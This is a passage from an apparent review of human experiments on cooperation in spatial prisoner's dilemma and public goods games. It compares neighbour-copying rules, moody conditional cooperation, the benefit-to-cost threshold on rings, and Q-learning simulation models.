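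The group also fitted the Fermi rule to the data, comparing each player with the highest-earning neighbour who had chosen the other strategy. With payoffs in euros, the best fit for 1/K was 1.20. One unit on the usual payoff scale was 20 cents in this experiment, so K was about 4 on that scale, whereas most grid simulations use 0.1 to 0.5. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma on the four-neighbour grid, cooperators die out at a K this high even when b is only 1.03. Cooperators were also more likely to switch than defectors, with fitted chances of 53% and 31% when payoffs were equal.

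Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the same 400 players again. They concluded that people revised their strategies consistently in both conditions, and that revising them this way does not promote cooperation on networks.

### Responding to neighbours and to one's own last move

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) came closer to Nowak and May's model in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*. They placed 169 students on a 13 by 13 torus with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid each player 7 cents, a defector got 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero, so b was 1.43 and S was 0. The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with shuffled neighbours and 58 in new fixed positions.

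Cooperation started above 50%, fell for about 25 rounds and then stayed near 20%. It was also about 20% throughout the shuffled rounds. Once people knew their neighbours were fixed again, they evidently tried to restart cooperation, which rose to 32% but soon fell back.

Under best-neighbour copying, simulations with these payoffs on a grid of this size ended with either no cooperators or nearly all cooperators, never with 20%. More than 70% of the students' choices fitted the rule, but about as many fitted it when the researchers randomly rearranged the recorded players on the grid a thousand times. In the questionnaires, nobody said they had copied their best neighbour. Grujić and colleagues conclude that the rule is not a good explanation, although their test cannot exclude it.

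A better predictor was how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round, together with the player's own last move. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the last part of the experiment, they were more likely than not to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected rarely cooperated, and did so slightly less often if more neighbours had cooperated. Economists use the term "conditional cooperators" for people who cooperate when others do. Grujić and colleagues added the word "moody" because the players' choices also depended on their own last move.

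In the first part, 125 players were conditional cooperators, 41 always or mostly defected, and 3 always or mostly cooperated. In the last part, the numbers were 91, 69 and 9. A simulation with this mix of types reproduced the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings. A simulation in which everyone followed the average rule roughly matched the level of cooperation but made earnings too similar.

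When the computer shuffled the neighbours, the pattern reversed, and conditional cooperators who had just cooperated did so again less often if more neighbours had cooperated. This makes sense if people cooperate to encourage the same neighbours to return the favour, since they can't do that when their neighbours change every round.

### A large grid and an uneven network

The 169 players may still have been too few for clusters to form. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the test with 1,229 students from 42 secondary schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a 25 by 25 torus with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on an uneven network, where most people had a few neighbours and some had up to 16. Copying models had predicted that uneven networks would be particularly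 good for cooperation.

The payoffs were in the same proportions as in the previous experiment, 7 for mutual cooperation and 10 for a defector against a cooperator. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with shuffled ones.

On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40%, then slowly to about 30%. In the shuffled rounds, cooperation was low from the start. The cooperation curves for the two networks were nearly identical, as were the distributions of how often individuals cooperated. On the uneven network, people with many neighbours cooperated about as often as people with few, although there were too few well-connected players for a precise comparison.

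The students again responded to their neighbours' actions and their own last move. The screen showed the neighbours' earnings, adjusted so that nobody could guess how many neighbours the others had. But the largest difference in earnings a player could see did not predict that player's next move.

In both Spanish studies, the same people played the shuffled rounds after dozens of rounds with fixed neighbours, so their low cooperation at the start of the shuffled rounds may reflect what they had already learnt. Traulsen's comparison is cleaner because each group played under only one condition, and it also showed no effect of fixed neighbours.

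Other researchers have explained the Spanish data differently. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fitted a model in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to a social norm.

### What conditional cooperation does to clusters

In the copying models, cooperators survive because a defector at the edge of a cluster of cooperators sees that a cooperator earns more, and switches. Among moody conditional cooperators, having several cooperating neighbours doesn't make a defector more likely to cooperate, so the cluster doesn't gain members this way.

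Clusters of cooperators also break up when their own members defect. Under best-neighbour copying without self-interaction, a 3 by 3 block of cooperators on the eight-neighbour grid survives up to b = 8/3. But if each member defects with a probability of 28%, the rate Traulsen and colleagues measured among players surrounded by cooperators, the chance that all nine cooperate in the next round is 0.72⁹, or about 5%. The real chance would probably be lower, because players at the edge also have defecting neighbours.

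Without stable clusters, the shape of the network has little effect. Suppose that a player who cooperated does so again with probability 0.3 + 0.6x, where x is the share of its neighbours who cooperated, and that a player who defected cooperates with probability 0.15. These values are illustrative, but they match the observation that cooperators tend to continue if at least three of eight neighbours cooperated. If the cooperators are scattered, x is the same as the overall share c, which settles where

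c = c(0.3 + 0.6c) + 0.15(1 − c).

The solution is c = 0.21. A population that starts with 60% cooperators comes within about one percentage point of this level after five rounds. The equation does not include the number of neighbours, so a grid, an uneven network and a well-mixed population all end at the same level.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reports simulations with a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, in which cooperation was the same in a well-mixed population and on very different networks. The experiment in Aragón later confirmed this. The model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation after the first rounds, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators gradually becoming defectors.

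### Rings on which cooperation lasts

Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. Theory predicts that in the donation game, under death-birth updating and weak selection, selection favours cooperators only if the benefit-to-cost ratio B/C exceeds the number of neighbours k.

The experimenters tested this rule on rings instead of grids, with each player linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points.

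In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and B/C = 6, in sessions of eight or nine players on average. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed, with no significant decline. It fell when neighbours were shuffled, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than with fixed neighbours.

In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in sessions of about 24. The experiment tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours (k) with a benefit-to-cost ratio (B/C) of 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations with B/C above k, cooperation was stable in the second half of the game and cooperators clustered together. In the other six it kept declining, and cooperation in the last round was no higher when B/C equalled k than when it was below k. Shuffling the players made cooperation decline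 even where B/C was above k.

The simple rule assumes a very large population. For a ring of 24 players, the exact formula by Taylor, Day and Wild puts the threshold at 2.2 for two neighbours, 5.5 for four and 11 for six, but the same three combinations are still the only ones above their thresholds.

### What could reconcile the results

The games in the Spanish experiments are not donation games. To compare them, Rand and colleagues used a general ratio, which on the usual scale is

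(b − S + 1)/(b − S − 1).

In a donation game this equals B/C. It exceeds k exactly when b − S < (k + 1)/(k − 1), the condition Allen, Lippner and Nowak proved for large grids.

| Experiment | Network | b and S | Ratio | Neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 by 4 grids | 1.5 and −0.5 | 3 | 4 | falls from 70%, as with shuffled neighbours |
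| Grujić and colleagues | 13 by 13 grid | 1.43 and 0 | 5.67 | 8 | falls to about 20%, as with shuffled neighbours |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 25 by 25 grid | 1.43 and 0 | 5.67 | 4 | falls to about 30%, as on the uneven network |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | small rings | 1.2 and −0.2 | 6 | 2 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | rings of about 24 | three donation games | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | stable only if the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours |

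The benefit-to-cost ratio (B/C) was below the number of neighbours in the first two experiments, so the rule predicts that cooperation fails in both. Traulsen's groups were even further from the threshold than the table suggests, because with only 16 players and four neighbours each, the exact condition requires B/C to be above 7, and it was 3.

The Aragón grid is the exception, because cooperation declined even though the ratio, 5.67, was above four. Rand and colleagues point out that there was only one grid and one uneven network, and that secondary-school students may experiment more than older players. The first objection seems weak, since cooperation fell in the same way in two populations of more than 600. The second is plausible but untested. Noisy copying gives another reason for the decline. Under the Fermi rule on a four-neighbour grid, cooperators die out above b = 1.078, far below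 the experiment's b = 1.43. But that model cannot explain why about 30% of the choices were still cooperative.

People seem to switch strategies at random less often when cooperation is going well. In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time when B/C was above k, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. At these rates, the 3 by 3 block of cooperators would have a 62% or 25% chance, respectively, of surviving a round intact. Rand and colleagues suggest that Traulsen's students switched so often because they correctly judged that the game was unfavourable to cooperation. Grujić and colleagues similarly argue that many of the apparently random changes are deliberate.

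Players can only copy successful neighbours if they know what those neighbours earned. Rand and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which players weren't shown this. In another experiment, by Kirchkamp and Nagel, players saw the earnings but had to work out the rules of the game, which probably made them experiment more. Neither problem arose in the three grid experiments above, in which players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings and knew the payoffs.

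The rule's success on rings does not show that people copy their neighbours. If B/C is above k, a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour earns B − kC, which is more than 0. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore behave as the rule predicts, without looking at anyone else's payoff. Rand and colleagues raise this possibility, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation fell in the Spanish games even though a cooperator could never earn less than 0.

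The number of neighbours may also have a separate effect. Two of the three successful combinations had only two neighbours, and a single action can reward or punish two people more easily than six. An experiment on a four-neighbour grid with a much higher ratio, such as 8 or 10, would help to distinguish between these explanations, especially if different people played the shuffled condition.

**One action for all neighbours.** In all these experiments, a player who wants to punish one defector has to defect against every neighbour, including those who cooperated. Jia, Romic and colleagues removed this restriction in *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency* (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025). They had 735 people play the prisoner's dilemma and varied how freely players could choose a separate action for each neighbour. More freedom led to more cooperation,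 higher wealth and less inequality. More freedom also increased trust and fairness in two other games, each with 735 players. The restriction, which the grid models share, may therefore partly explain why people cooperate so little in the grid experiments.

### Learning by trial and error

If people don't copy their neighbours, a model needs another way for them to change their behaviour. One option is reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has worked for them and need no information about what others earn. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use in games of cooperation, trust, fairness and sharing resources.

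In one simple version, each player aspires to a certain payoff. If it earns more than that, it tends to repeat its last action, and otherwise it tends to switch. This could explain the moody pattern, because a cooperator among cooperators is satisfied and keeps cooperating, while a defector among cooperators has even less reason to change and keeps defecting. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* reproduced both kinds of conditional cooperation with aspiration learning. As in the experiments, its results did not depend on the structure of the population.

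Most recent grid studies use Q-learning instead. Each player keeps a table with a value Q for each action in each situation, such as "one of my four neighbours cooperated". The player usually takes the action with the higher value, but with a small probability ε it chooses at random. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + γ × highest Q in the new situation)

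The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Many studies use α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

Suppose a player surrounded by defectors values cooperating at 2.0 and defecting at 2.1. It cooperates by chance and loses 0.1, but one neighbour cooperates in the next round, and the best action then is worth 3. The value of cooperating becomes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.06. If this happens again, the value rises to 2.11, and the player now prefers to cooperate among defectors, even though it loses payoff each time it does so. A player that copies its neighbours would never learn this, because it has no cooperating neighbour to copy.

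According to the 2026 review, two Q-learners that play only each other, without a grid, can learn to cooperate if they learn slowly and value future rewards. They do so by repeating an action that worked and changing one that didn't.

### A lower threshold in the public goods game

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, compared copying with learning on the same four-neighbour grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each player's payoff came only from the group centred on it. The learners distinguished between having mostly cooperators, mostly defectors or equal numbers of each among their four neighbours.

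| Rule | Cooperation appears above |
|---|---|
| Fermi rule, K = 0.1 | r = 4.59 |
| Q-learning | r = 3.29 |
| Q-learning, with loners | r = 2.02 |

Learning thus made cooperation possible at a much lower multiplier r. Under Q-learning, cooperators were scattered evenly over the grid, whereas under the Fermi rule they survived in clusters.

Cooperation arose mainly among players who had more defecting than cooperating neighbours. At r = 3.29, a cooperator with no cooperating neighbour loses 0.34, but one with a single cooperating neighbour earns 0.32. A defector with a single cooperating neighbour earns more, 0.66, but is likely to make that neighbour defect again. Zheng and colleagues explain that players who remember the past and value the future learn to avoid being surrounded only by defectors, so they sometimes cooperate despite the lower immediate payoff. When players forgot quickly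 or cared little about the future, cooperation failed.

The threshold with loners is almost the same as the r = 2 that Szabó and Hauert found for copying, but the travelling waves of cooperators, defectors and loners disappeared. Between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, increasing the multiplier reduced cooperation.

A grid of defectors is an absorbing state under copying, but Q-learners with ε = 0.01 can always start cooperating again because they choose a random action in 1% of their decisions.

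### Do the learning models fit people?

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.1 and S = −0.1 on a 50 by 50 grid, with between 1 and 12 neighbours per player. Players became more likely to cooperate as the share of cooperating neighbours rose, although this conditional cooperation was not built into the model. They could not react to their own last move because their tables recorded only what their neighbours did.

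Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. Ku and colleagues attribute this to information, since players with few neighbours know too little, while players with many cannot learn what to do in every situation. The table they must learn has 8 values for three neighbours and 26 for twelve. But adding neighbours also changes how many people a player interacts with, so the simulations cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of more interactions. Under death-birth updating, the ratio B/C = 11 implied by these payoffs would favour cooperators with up to ten neighbours.

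On uneven networks, players with four neighbours cooperated most, while those with the most neighbours hardly cooperated. In copying models, the best-connected players usually cooperate most. Neither pattern appeared in the experiment in Aragón, but it had few well-connected players, so it is only weak evidence against both.

The time scale is a bigger problem, because Ku and colleagues ran their simulations for two million rounds, whereas cooperation in the experiments fell within about 25. According to the 2026 review, researchers have hardly tested reinforcement learning directly on people, and other learning rules may fit the existing data equally well.
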